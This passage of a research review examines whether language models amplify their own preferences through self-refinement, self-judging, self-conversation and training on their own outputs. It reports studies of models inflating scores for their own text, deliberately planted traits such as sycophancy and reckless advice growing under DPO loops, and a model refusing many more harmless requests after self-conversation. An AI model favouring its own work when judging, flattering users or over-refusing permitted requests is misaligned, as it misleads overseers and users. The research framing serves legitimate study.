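With f = 0.1, that chance is 10% for the first draft and 69% after ten rounds.

Another experiment by Xu and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of selection. They had three models write k separate translations of each Yoruba sentence and score them all without rewriting any, as one would when choosing the best outputs for further training. The table gives the bias they measured and, in brackets, the bias that constant quality and random noise would produce, with the amount of noise fitted to the first and last rows.

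| Drafts (k) | DeepSeekMoE | Mixtral | LLaMA2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 16.1 (16.6) | 10.1 (15.4) | 14.1 (14.8) |
| 8 | 16.7 (17.3) | 13.0 (16.6) | 19.8 (17.1) |
| 16 | 18.0 (18.0) | 16.9 (17.6) | 20.7 (19.1) |
| 32 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

Noise alone predicts DeepSeekMoE's figures closely and LLaMA2's fairly well, but it predicts Mixtral's badly, because Mixtral's bias fell before it rose. The effects of model size and reference-based feedback are also consistent with noise, since a more accurate critic makes smaller errors, so text is less likely to be selected because of a lucky score.

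Noise can't explain the bias in the first drafts, though, because the loop hasn't selected anything yet. GPT-3.5 overrated its translations by 19.6 points before revising them. Random error also doesn't favour fluent text, so the gains in fluency must have come from the rewriting or from a critic that scores fluent text higher.

Selection also can't explain the result of the paraphrase test, because nothing was discarded. Xu and colleagues translated 100 Yoruba sentences with a separate system, Madlad-400, and asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to reword the results in their own style, without trying to improve them. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated the original translations, but after a single paraphrase the bias of all three models rose. Xu and colleagues attribute this mainly to a fall in quality that the models mistook for an improvement. This is the paper's best evidence that models like their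 own style, but the models didn't score each other's paraphrases, so we can't tell whether each prefers its own wording or polished wording in general. BLEURT may also score a paraphrase lower because its wording is further from the reference.

In one version of the mathematics task, the model solved each problem ten more times and replaced its current answer if the majority disagreed with it. An answer that matched the majority scored 1. Bias rose here as well. Once the most common answer has replaced the first one, the next vote will usually confirm it, right or wrong, so luck in scoring is again not the obvious reason for the rise. This strengthens an initial preference, as majority voting is designed to do.

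A simple way to test whether the high scores were luck would be to have the model score each surviving text again in a fresh conversation after the last round. If they were lucky, the new scores should fall back towards the first draft's level, but they should stay high if the model really rates the text more highly.

### Essays, with every rewrite kept

Pan and colleagues found inflated scores in a loop that keeps every revision, so the inflation can't come from selecting the highest-scoring ones. They started with 23 human-written college application essays. The same model acted as author and judge for five rounds, with a rubric covering grammar, depth, detail and style, plus an overall score from 1 to 10. They ran each essay with four combinations of history for the author and judge, which gave 92 chains each for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

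Each version received three kinds of score. The online judge worked inside the loop, where it gave the advice and saw earlier rounds. The offline judge was the same model with the same rubric, but it saw one essay at a time and did not influence the rewriting. The human scores came from 23 paid annotators with a background in the humanities. Three of them rated each essay, and nobody rated two versions from the same chain.

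With GPT-3.5, the online judge and the annotators roughly agreed about the original essays. In later rounds, the online judge's scores rose well above the annotators' scores, which fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the annotators'. So the inflation depended on scoring the essays inside the loop, not simply on GPT-3.5 having rewritten them.

Pan and colleagues suspect that an author and a judge with the same history come to misread the rubric in the same way. The gap was clear when both saw one earlier round and larger when both saw three, but it was not statistically significant when one saw more rounds than the other. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that a judge raises its score because it sees the author following its advice, since a judge with three rounds of history can see this however many rounds the author sees. But each combination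 had only 23 essays per model, so a real gap could easily have failed to reach significance.

GPT-4 also scored its essays higher than the annotators did, but by a smaller margin, and the human scores were rising in the later rounds. Together with the LLaMA2 results, this suggests that stronger models are less prone to the problem. But this compares only two models on one task, and later work on self-preference doesn't show bias shrinking as models become more capable.

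In Xu and colleagues' loop, the model scored each text without seeing the earlier rounds, much like the offline judge, yet its scores inflated and the judge's didn't. One possible reason is that their loop, unlike the essay loop, discarded low-scoring rewrites, which would fit the noise explanation. Another is that an English essay is easier to judge than a translation from Yoruba.

### Why would a model favour its own text?

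Self-preference, the tendency to rate one's own text above equally good text by others, is a possible source of the bias in first drafts. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked each model which of two summaries was better and which one it had written. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries 73.5% of the time. After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the same relationship held for models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels.

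Panickssery and colleagues say that this correlation doesn't prove causation. They also swapped the labels that told the judge who had written each summary. On one of two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred whichever summary was labeled as their own. On the other set, and for Llama 2 generally, the swap made no clear difference.

A rival explanation is familiarity. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, and a model's own output tends to have low perplexity for it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared models' verdicts with human ones on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. Perplexities weren't available for GPT-4, but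 most of the open models tested favoured low-perplexity replies more than people did, and to about the same degree whether or not the reply was their own. If this explanation is right, a model favours its own text because that text is predictable to it, which is the preference the like-minded critic of the iterated-learning models would need.

Both studies have to account for the possibility that a model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted judgment of quality from the model's score, much as Xu and colleagues did. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses tasks with known answers and concludes that much of stronger models' self-preference is justified. Harmful self-preference, in which a model favours its own wrong answer, appears mainly on questions the model handles badly.

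Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, pointed out that even this harmful part may have nothing to do with authorship. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is right, and so will sometimes vote for its own by chance. Their control replaces the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model:

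excess = P(judge votes for its own inferior answer) − P(judge votes for another model's inferior answer)

In the control, both answers are compared with the same better one. Across 37,448 comparisons, it accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 points above the control rate. Qwen2.5 72B did so 62.0% of the time, 19.3 points above the control rate, and in general more of the bias remained in larger models. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary experiment, the difference was negative for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, meaning that among summaries a stronger model had judged inferior, they favoured other models' more often than their own.

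A remainder of about 10% is small on average, but it can be large for a particular model and task. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked twelve models whether pieces of code would pass given tests, and then checked the verdicts by running the code. Their measure is a ratio:

ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

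A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and GPT-5's ratio was 20. 97% of its verdicts were right, but its mistakes were concentrated on its own code. A strong programmer's errors are subtle, which could explain some of this, so Pombal and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was still between 5 and 12. On medical conversations, where the criteria are partly a matter of opinion, GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points out of 100 relative to a panel of models, while the Llama models scored themselves more harshly than they scored others.

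Pombal and colleagues also tested the two proposed causes on nine open models. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. Among texts with similarly low perplexity, the ratio was still 1.48, so familiarity isn't the whole explanation. The evidence for recognition is also limited, since a model may claim a text as its own because it rates the text highly.

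Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style from the comparison by having models choose story elements from a fixed list. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 of the 200 elements, 30 times over. All ten then rated the resulting sets from 1 to 7, and seven rated their own sets higher on average. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. After these changes, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

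The judges then saw each set with a label saying who had made it, which was sometimes false. A set labelled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher than the same set labelled as another model's, and the true author made no difference. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for sets labelled as its own, whereas GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for sets labelled as someone else's. Labelling research proposals as the judge's own raised their overall score but lowered their feasibility score.

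Chae and colleagues warn that self-refinement may trigger this bias when the prompt identifies the text as the model's own work. That is unlikely to explain the translation results, because the feedback prompt in that experiment presented the text as a machine translation without identifying its source.

More basically, self-preference does not by itself imply amplification. In self-refinement, every version after the first rewrite is the model's own, so a fixed bonus for its own text raises all their scores equally and cancels out when the model compares an old draft with a new one. For the overrating to grow, the bonus would have to increase with each version. Familiarity could cause this if rewriting steadily lowers a text's perplexity and the critic gives lower-perplexity text higher scores. The paraphrase test is consistent with one step of this process, but none of these experiments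 tracked perplexity from round to round, so it remains a conjecture.

### Does a model defend its own draft?

If a model is attached to its own wording, it might turn down valid corrections. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this on IFEval, a set of writing tasks whose instructions a program can check, such as avoiding commas or including a certain word. They collected drafts that broke an instruction and, for each, found one small edit that the program confirmed as a fix. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit within the same conversation. A model from a different family made the same decision without that history. The measure is

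G = r_author − r_fresh

where r is the share of good fixes rejected. A positive G would mean that authors resist corrections to their own work.

In 85 comparisons, models that had written the draft rejected 15.3% of the fixes, and fresh models rejected 20.4%. The gap was −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so there was no sign that writing a draft makes a model more likely to reject fixes to it. A classifier attributed 38 of the 39 rejections by the models that wrote the drafts to a fault the model found in the edit, such as a broken rhyme scheme, and only one to a preference for the original.

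The pooled figure hides large differences among the fresh models, which rejected between 8.8% and 43.6% of fixes. The four author models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, judged the same drafts and all rejected between 13.7% and 17.5%. Llama's gap of −28.2 points therefore reflects the strictness of the fresh judges more than Llama's own behavior. Having every other model judge every draft would have averaged out these differences in strictness. Guey and Bougault say that they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points.

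Guey and Bougault's result also doesn't contradict the growing self-scores in translation. Each model decided on only one edit, so nothing could build up over several rounds, and the edits were small and easy to check. They chose mid-tier models because the strongest ones make too few mistakes on IFEval. Self-preference may also be weak on this benchmark. Pombal and colleagues used it too, and most of their judges had ratios between 1.0 and 1.3 on it, although several of the same judges strongly favoured their own code.

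## Do a model's values and character grow stronger when it repeatedly revises itself?

A model's values and opinions are preferences too. If self-refinement amplifies initial preferences, a model that leans towards honesty should lean further with each round of self-criticism, and a value it holds weakly should fade. A search found no experiment that tests this directly by measuring several values before the loop and after each round. In existing experiments, models talk to copies of themselves, rewrite their own instructions or reconsider an earlier judgement.

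In their results, a preference can seem to grow when the model is only drifting back to its defaults, for instance after a role or another author's text has pushed it away from them. The text may also change less with each revision, whether the preference grows, shrinks or stays the same.

### Opinions over twenty turns

Ko and Geiping (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. They had two copies of the same model discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. In one condition, neither copy had a side to defend. After each turn, the models rated their stance from 1 to 5 on a fixed questionnaire, with the whole conversation in their prompt.

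The models settled at different levels, with Grok 4.1 remaining on the supportive side and Claude Haiku 4.5 below the midpoint. They did not become steadily more extreme, and Ko and Geiping conclude that talking to a copy doesn't consistently amplify a model's stance.

This counts against the claim, but not heavily, because the models were discussing topics rather than criticising and rewriting a draft. The reported levels also appear to be averages over topics, which could hide opinions becoming stronger. If a model moves from 4 to 5 on one topic and from 2 to 1 on another, both opinions have become stronger but the average is still 3. Plotting the last stance against the first for each topic, as Perez and colleagues did for texts, would show whether this happened.

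The models' style changed more clearly. Ko and Geiping converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic. Replies from different models started close together and moved apart until each model's final replies formed a separate cluster. Claude Haiku, for instance, often commented on the conversation itself, averaging 0.33 for this habit on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5.

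All conversations on a given topic opened with the same neutral statement, so each model seems to have returned to its defaults as its own text filled the prompt. The habit scores are averages over all turns, so we can't tell from them whether a habit grew.

Where a conversation ends up depends partly on which models take part. When two different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each talked to a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way towards its partners' usual end points, and Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way.

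### Six models that rewrote their own instructions

Stroganov studied values over many more revisions. In each of his 54 runs, a model started with an empty system prompt, drafted a new one and tried it in conversations. It then adopted the draft, rejected it or declared that no further change was needed. Each of six models did three runs with an instruction that set no goal, three with an instruction to make itself happier, and three with an instruction to make itself better. Runs could last up to 20 versions, but he let one GPT-4o run continue to 101.

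Whether a model stopped depended more on which model it was than on the instruction. The table's last three columns come from the blind audit of the runs in which models tried to improve themselves.

| Model | Runs it chose to end | Drafts rejected | New version better | Old version better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
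| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The models that kept revising made different kinds of changes. GPT-4o mostly changed the wording. Between versions 49 and 50 of its longest run, it kept the same eight sections, changed "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" to "Dynamic", and called the result a significant improvement. Grok-4 tended to add text, and one of its new versions differed from the last only by the words "health literacy". GPT-5.1, when asked to make itself happier, wrote itself more and more permissions to feel good, and one of its prompts reached 2,813 words. Gemini invented characters such as the Weaver, the Gardener and the Prism, each of which criticised the one before. In one run, the same few characters returned every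 four or five versions.

The stated values changed much less than the text did. Honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs, and they were there from the first version. Helpfulness fell just short because GPT-4o expressed it in only four runs. The values that models most often added later were adaptability, safety and care.

Stroganov tracked values across versions by searching every prompt for groups of related words. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point dropped a core group (honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty) from the prompt. Some of these losses may only be changes of wording. For example, GPT-4o often expresses honesty as accuracy and transparency, and neither word is in the honesty group.

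In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make itself happier by writing a 269-word prompt and repeatedly revising it. It expanded the prompt to 371 words, then cut it to 188, 73, 50 and finally eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Truth and curiosity survived, while the words for helpfulness and uncertainty disappeared. This looks a lot like revision keeping the model's strong values and dropping its weak ones, but the model had decided that instructions for applying its values were unnecessary, and an eight-word prompt has room for very few values. Nobody had measured beforehand how strongly Sonnet held each value, so we can't say that it dropped the weak ones.

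Stroganov also measured how similar the final prompts were. For any two prompts, he divided the number of value groups they shared by the number that appeared in either. The average was 0.59 for two prompts by the same model and 0.48 for prompts by different models. Shuffling the model names at random gave about 0.49 for "same-model" pairs, so the difference is real but modest. The final prompts are therefore somewhat characteristic of the model that wrote them. Showing that rewriting made them more characteristic would require the same figures for the first versions.

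His comparison with the unmodified models suggests that it didn't. For all five models compared, the final prompts matched the model's own direct answers about its values more closely than they matched other models' answers, by 0.03 to 0.17 on the same scale. The loop seems to have produced prompts that state values the model would have stated anyway. However, the direct answers typically touched on 11 to 13 of the 14 value groups, and the method records only whether a group is present, so it would miss a value that grew from a passing mention to the main theme of a prompt.

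On this evidence, the models kept the widely shared values, other values appeared and disappeared, and there is no clear case of amplification. The largest change in character occurred when GPT-4o was instructed to become happier. It began by describing itself as an AI without human emotions, and about 15 versions later one of its prompts opened with "In the boundless dance of existence, I find deep joy". This change was in the instructed direction, as it was with the increasingly negative restaurant review.

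### Stated values and actual conduct

A model might repeatedly write "honesty" into its instructions without becoming more honest. Only the blind audit in Stroganov's study examines the resulting answers.

In 20 comparisons spanning the first to the 96th version of GPT-4o's prompt, the judge never reliably preferred an answer written under the new prompt or the old one. The rewording may have changed nothing that mattered, or the judge, which was GPT-4o itself, may always favour whichever answer comes first. In that case, swapping the answers would flip every verdict and make all 20 comparisons inconclusive, even if the answers were very different. An independent judge could settle which explanation is right.

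Claude Opus 4.5's good result also needs qualifying, because five of its seven wins came from comparing its first prompt with no prompt. Its later revisions won two comparisons, lost one and made no reliable difference in another. GPT-5.1's prompts grew long, and the judge often preferred the shorter, more focused answers the model had given under the previous version of the prompt. For all the models, the judge was asked which answer served the user better, not which was more honest or curious, so even the audit doesn't show whether any value became stronger in practice.

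An experiment in *Layered Mutability* (2026) found that restoring an agent's original self-description did not fully restore its behaviour. The original description called for careful answers that acknowledge uncertainty. The researchers replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive answers with few caveats, and let the agent build up memories over repeated interactions. When they restored the original description but kept the memories, the agent remained more decisive than at the start, and its answers no longer fitted the description well.

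The stored text, not the description, was sustaining the habit. Similarly, if a self-refinement loop keeps all earlier drafts in the prompt, a trait in those drafts might persist even after the instructions change.

### When a model's own values replace the ones it was given

*Reflect* (2026) briefly reports the clearest sign of a model's own values entering a self-criticism loop. It adapted Self-Refine so that a model would criticise and rewrite its answers according to a given list of principles. The model sometimes judged its draft by other principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which it had probably learned in training. This made the answers worse by the standard of the list. Changing the prompts to keep the model's attention on the list led to good results.

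There are no figures for how often this happened, but it suggests that defaults could return when the critic applies its own standards and the rewrite follows the critic. A better prompt was enough to counteract this, which suggests the tendency was not very strong.

Style shows a similar pattern. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes a study of literary translation, covering nine models and seven language pairs, in which refinement moved translations towards the refining model's usual style more than it corrected the draft's mistakes. If the draft came from elsewhere, this shift is a return to the model's defaults. A draft the model wrote itself should already be close to those defaults, which leaves less room for such a shift.

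Models may also fall back on their defaults when they play a character. In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 play 25 characters, ranging from deeply helpful to ruthless, in a simulated world where water was scarce. The characters could occasionally reflect on their memories and revise their lists of moral rules. Over nine runs, they added 111 rules, and the largest group (27) was about not deceiving oneself. Even Drusa, one of the ruthless characters, added "I will not use spiritual language to mask the will to power".

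This sort of self-examination may come from the model's training rather than its assigned role, but the prompt also encouraged it by showing each character's original and current descriptions together and asking whether the character had changed. Ng and colleagues say they would need a comparison without assigned personalities to tell these explanations apart.

### Rewrites that change less and less

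If a model keeps revising the same text, the revisions often get smaller. DeVilling (2025), in *Why LLMs can’t self-correct without grounding*, calls this the Mirror Loop. He gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash tasks in arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection, and asked them to review and improve their previous answer ten times, for a total of 144 sequences. In some sequences, the model received one piece of outside information at the third round, such as the result of a calculation or of running the code.

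He measured change mainly by edit distance, the number of small edits needed to turn one version into the next, adjusted for length. Without outside information, the distance fell by about 55%, from 0.193 in the early rounds to 0.087 in the late ones. It fell by about 84% for Claude, 59% for GPT-4o-mini and 37% for Gemini. Answers stayed roughly the same length, and wrong answers often stayed wrong while the writing became tidier. After an outside check, the amount of change rose by 28%.

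This is good evidence of settling, at least for small models from 2024 and early 2025. It is little evidence about amplification, because edit distance measures the size of a change but not its direction. Suppose the share of essays opening with an anecdote rises from 50% to 70%, 80% and 85% over three rounds. The changes get smaller each round even though the preference keeps growing. They would shrink in the same way if the share fell from 50% to 30%, 20% and 15%. Distinguishing these cases would require measuring particular traits in each version as well as the distance between versions.

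Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, found that performance also levels off when a model repeatedly corrects its answers on moral grounds. They argue that the repeated instruction activates moral concepts in the model, which reduce its uncertainty, and that performance stabilises as those concepts do. Since every round contains an instruction to be moral, the result shows how models respond to that instruction, not that a moral preference grows on its own. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a model on its own verdicts about moral arguments. The model became more decisive, but the way a question was framed could still sway it.

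### Conversations between copies of the same model

In 2025, Anthropic reported a stranger kind of convergence in the system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes how the company tested the model. When two copies of the model talked freely, they tended to end up in what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, in about 90% of conversations or more, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges made up largely of symbols.

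Other models do this too. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran five 60-message conversations with each of seven models. Each conversation began with "Hello!" and had no task. Qwen3 235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached the spiritual or symbolic stage before the halfway point and stayed there. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly didn't get that far.

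One explanation, which Ko and Geiping credit to the blogger Scott Alexander, is that small biases build up. Each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth, and over dozens of turns this adds up to bliss. That would be amplification, but it isn't obviously the kind the claim describes, because models seldom mention cosmic unity in their first replies. It looks more like a weak tendency that came to dominate. The claim might still hold if the strong initial preference is for something else, such as agreement or warmth, and the spiritual talk is a by-product. Testing this would require measuring warmth, agreement and spiritual language separately from the first message onwards.

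It is also unclear how much the themes come from the models and how much from the situation. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) used prompts that kept a model's attention on its own processing. Models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families all reported experience in the first person, and their descriptions of this state were more alike than their descriptions in the control conditions. Two copies of a model with nothing to do but talk to each other may easily end up discussing themselves, whatever their preferences.

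Lopez-Sola and colleagues also surveyed six of the models before and after these conversations. One survey asked how good, safe, enticing and alive the world is. Beforehand, the models as a group gave lower ratings than a sample of 5,171 people. Afterwards, all four ratings had risen towards the human average, so the models' initial pessimism had weakened. A second survey covered 119 positions on subjects such as truth, morality and human nature. The models' answers after a conversation were less favourable to mechanistic explanations of the world and more favourable to the views that truth and morality are relative and that nature is conscious.

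Several models shared the largest shifts, which is hard to reconcile with each model amplifying its own distinctive views. The models may have returned to defaults in an unusual sense, with long conversations partly undoing their training as assistants. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also gave the first survey to two versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The version trained only to predict text scored within the human range on three of the four ratings, while the version further trained as an assistant scored lower on those three. But this comparison covers only one model, which wasn't among those that held conversations.

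The simplest explanation is that the models answered the surveys with 60 messages of often mystical conversation in their prompts, which would influence anyone's answers. The prompt that set up the conversation changed some positions by itself, but the full conversation changed more.

The second survey could provide a decent test of the claim. It measures the strength of each of the 119 positions before and after the conversation, so one could check whether the positions that started strong became stronger and the rest weaker. Lopez-Sola and colleagues instead report which positions changed most. They also gave this survey after only one conversation per model, so the test would need more data.

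Unlike most studies of values, this study also measured behaviour. After talking to a copy of themselves, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek gave safe responses to harmful requests markedly more often. The spiritual themes of those conversations may explain little of the change, since a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek less likely to comply. More caution is not always better judgement, as Grok 4.3 refused about six times as many harmless requests as before.

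### Does self-reflection reduce social bias?

Social biases are among the tendencies people most want self-criticism to weaken. *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does so in four small open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model read descriptions of a person, based on twelve pairs of opposites such as young or old, tall or short, and Christian or Muslim, and said whether each description fitted common expectations, contradicted them or couldn't be evaluated. The researchers then told it to review its understanding and make sure it was unbiased.

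The researchers also found a direction in each model's internal representations that separates pleasant words from unpleasant ones, and measured where the word "person" fell along it after each description. In an unbiased model, the position would be the same whoever the person was. After reflection, the variance of these positions fell by an average of 73% to 88%, depending on the model, so the initial bias weakened rather than grew. Even with the least guidance on how to reflect, the variance fell by 55% to 82%.

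The results for individual groups were less encouraging. For each pair of opposites, Zhang and colleagues calculated

bias = (mean position for one group − mean position for its opposite) / standard deviation of all positions

The size of this score fell in only 53% of cases for Llama 3.1 and 70% for Qwen2.5, with the other two models in between. The researchers conclude that reflection can amplify particular biases while reducing bias overall.

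Part of that amplification may come from the formula, which divides the gap between two groups by the standard deviation. Suppose the gap is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 1, which gives a score of 0.4. If reflection cuts the variance by 75%, the standard deviation halves to 0.5. If the gap shrinks only to 0.3, the score rises to 0.6. The bias then counts as amplified even though the model treats the two groups more alike than before. The score shows which biases shrink more slowly than the rest.

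The models' answers give some independent support for uneven effects. Llama 3 8B's initial answers showed a gap of 247 between tall and short people and a gap of 81 between heterosexual and homosexual people. After reflection, its answers about both tall and short people moved strongly towards the neutral answer, "cannot be evaluated". Zhang and colleagues found that, among descriptions the model had first said contradicted expectations, it switched to the neutral answer for 86.5% of those that mentioned a heterosexual person but only 48.1% of those that mentioned a homosexual person.

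In this example, the larger initial bias shrank, while the smaller one was harder to reduce or even grew. This is the opposite of what the claim implies, but it is only one example, chosen to illustrate a risk. The instruction also told the models which way to move. They reflected only once, so we don't know whether more rounds would have reduced the remaining bias or strengthened it.

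## Does training a model on its own outputs amplify its traits?

Unlike self-refinement, a self-training loop changes the model's weights, because it trains the model on its own outputs. A trait that grows in one cycle is then present in every later conversation and in the data for the next cycle. Developers already do something similar by training new models partly on text from older ones.

The experiments use two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives prompts with finished responses, and training adjusts the weights to make those responses more probable. This is imitation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. For a single pair, training reduces this quantity:

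loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)) ] )

Here π is the model in training, y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. π_ref is a frozen reference model, and a larger β keeps the trained model closer to it. The formula doesn't include the reason a response was chosen, so training strengthens whatever distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones, including accidental differences such as length.

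### Planting a trait and copying it

Roe and colleagues planted seven traits in Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The traits were mystical bliss, superstitious belief in luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, contempt for humanity, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and "misalignment" (here, reckless financial advice). They planted each trait by fine-tuning the original model on a small set of examples. The resulting seed model answered open-ended questions about work, health and personal dilemmas, and its answers became the training data for the next cycle. Each cycle normally restarted from the original model.

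Under supervised fine-tuning, the traits mostly held steady or decayed. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, bliss stayed roughly level, and in some runs it lasted for 20 cycles without growing. The cases of amplification, which the researchers defined as a rise of at least 15 points out of 100, were scattered among runs with little data. Belief in luck grew when the seed set had 24 examples and each cycle had 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 seed examples it fell to nearly zero by the sixth cycle. More seed examples normally plant a stronger trait, so this is the opposite of what we would expect if strong traits grew and weak ones faded.

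Roe and colleagues then repeated the runs in which a trait had grown, changing only the random numbers used in sampling and training. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 repeats, and 36 of those 43 involved hopelessness. When they also retrained the seed model, it grew in only 1 of 170. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems because many of the retrained seed models never acquired the trait. For hopelessness, 14 seed examples were enough to pass a score of 5, 16 to pass 40 and 18 to pass 80, so a slightly different training run could produce a seed model with no trait to amplify.

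A second set of runs imitated training on web pages. The models continued neutral opening phrases into whole documents, which became the training data for the next cycle. Only 12 of 270 runs amplified: five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment. The definition is lenient in that a single high score at any cycle from the fourth onwards is enough, but it excludes runs whose seed model already scores above 85, because their scores cannot rise by 15 points.

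When traits did grow, the text usually got worse. The luckiest model ended up writing little except lucky emojis, and the hopeless models repeated apologies or echoed the prompt. Roe and colleagues think this naturally limits amplification, since people would notice such a model and stop using its output. Sycophancy is a worrying exception because the amplified models remained fluent, despite falling into stock phrases of praise, and encouraged users who planned to stop taking medication or max out their credit cards.

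### Why DPO gave a different result

In the DPO runs, Roe and colleagues used the latest model's responses as chosen and the original model's as rejected, to represent users who always prefer the newest version. The planted trait was the main difference between the two models, so each cycle rewarded the model for moving further from the original, even though no judge looked at the trait.

Training reliably amplified traits when each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights. On Qwen3 4B, belief in luck grew in every run with at least 80 pairs per cycle. Bliss also grew strongly, contempt for humanity moderately and misalignment very little. Restarting from the original model at each cycle removed nearly all of the effect. Only one restarted configuration, with a large data set and a learning rate that never fell, still produced amplification, and its scores stopped rising after the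 second cycle.

Coherence scores mostly stayed high in the continuing runs, although sentences became much shorter. The number of plausible next words also increased as the trait grew, so the models weren't just repeating one phrase. Roe and colleagues therefore consider this the most concerning of their set-ups, because a model can become much more biased and still seem to work.

They conclude that amplification probably comes from continual training and recommend limiting it. Their control experiments suggest a narrower conclusion, that carrying the weights forward isn't enough without a training signal that favours the trait. When they trained Qwen3 4B on its own documents without ever resetting the weights, no trait grew significantly. Under supervised fine-tuning, continuing from the last model made little difference to hopelessness. Amplification was also reliable when the rejected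 responses came from the model two cycles back instead of the original model, because that earlier model usually showed slightly less of the trait.

### What happens if preference training never stops

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, worked out the long-run behaviour of such loops mathematically. They mainly analyse a close relative of DPO called identity preference optimisation, and they reach the same qualitative conclusions for DPO. Suppose a prompt has a fixed set of possible answers, and people prefer answer i to answer j with probability P_ij. If π_t(i) is the probability that the model gives answer i in round t, then

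π_{t+1}(i) ∝ π_t(i)^α · π_ref(i)^(1−α) · exp(β · Σ_j P_ij · μ_t(j))

The first two factors together form an anchor that limits how far the model moves. The anchor is the original model when α = 0 and the latest model when α = 1. The last factor raises the probability of answers that people prefer to those drawn from μ_t, a mixture in which a share λ of the answers comes from the latest model. A larger β moves the model further from the anchor here, whereas in the DPO formula it keeps the model closer.

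Take two answers, A and B, where people prefer A 70% of the time but the model initially gives A only 10% of the time. With β = 5, the last factor multiplies the odds of A by about 2.7 in every round. The anchor determines whether those gains accumulate:

| Anchor | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (α = 0) | 10% | 23% | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| Halfway (α = 0.5) | 10% | 23% | 33% | 44% | 45% |
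| Latest model (α = 1) | 10% | 23% | 45% | 94% | 100% |

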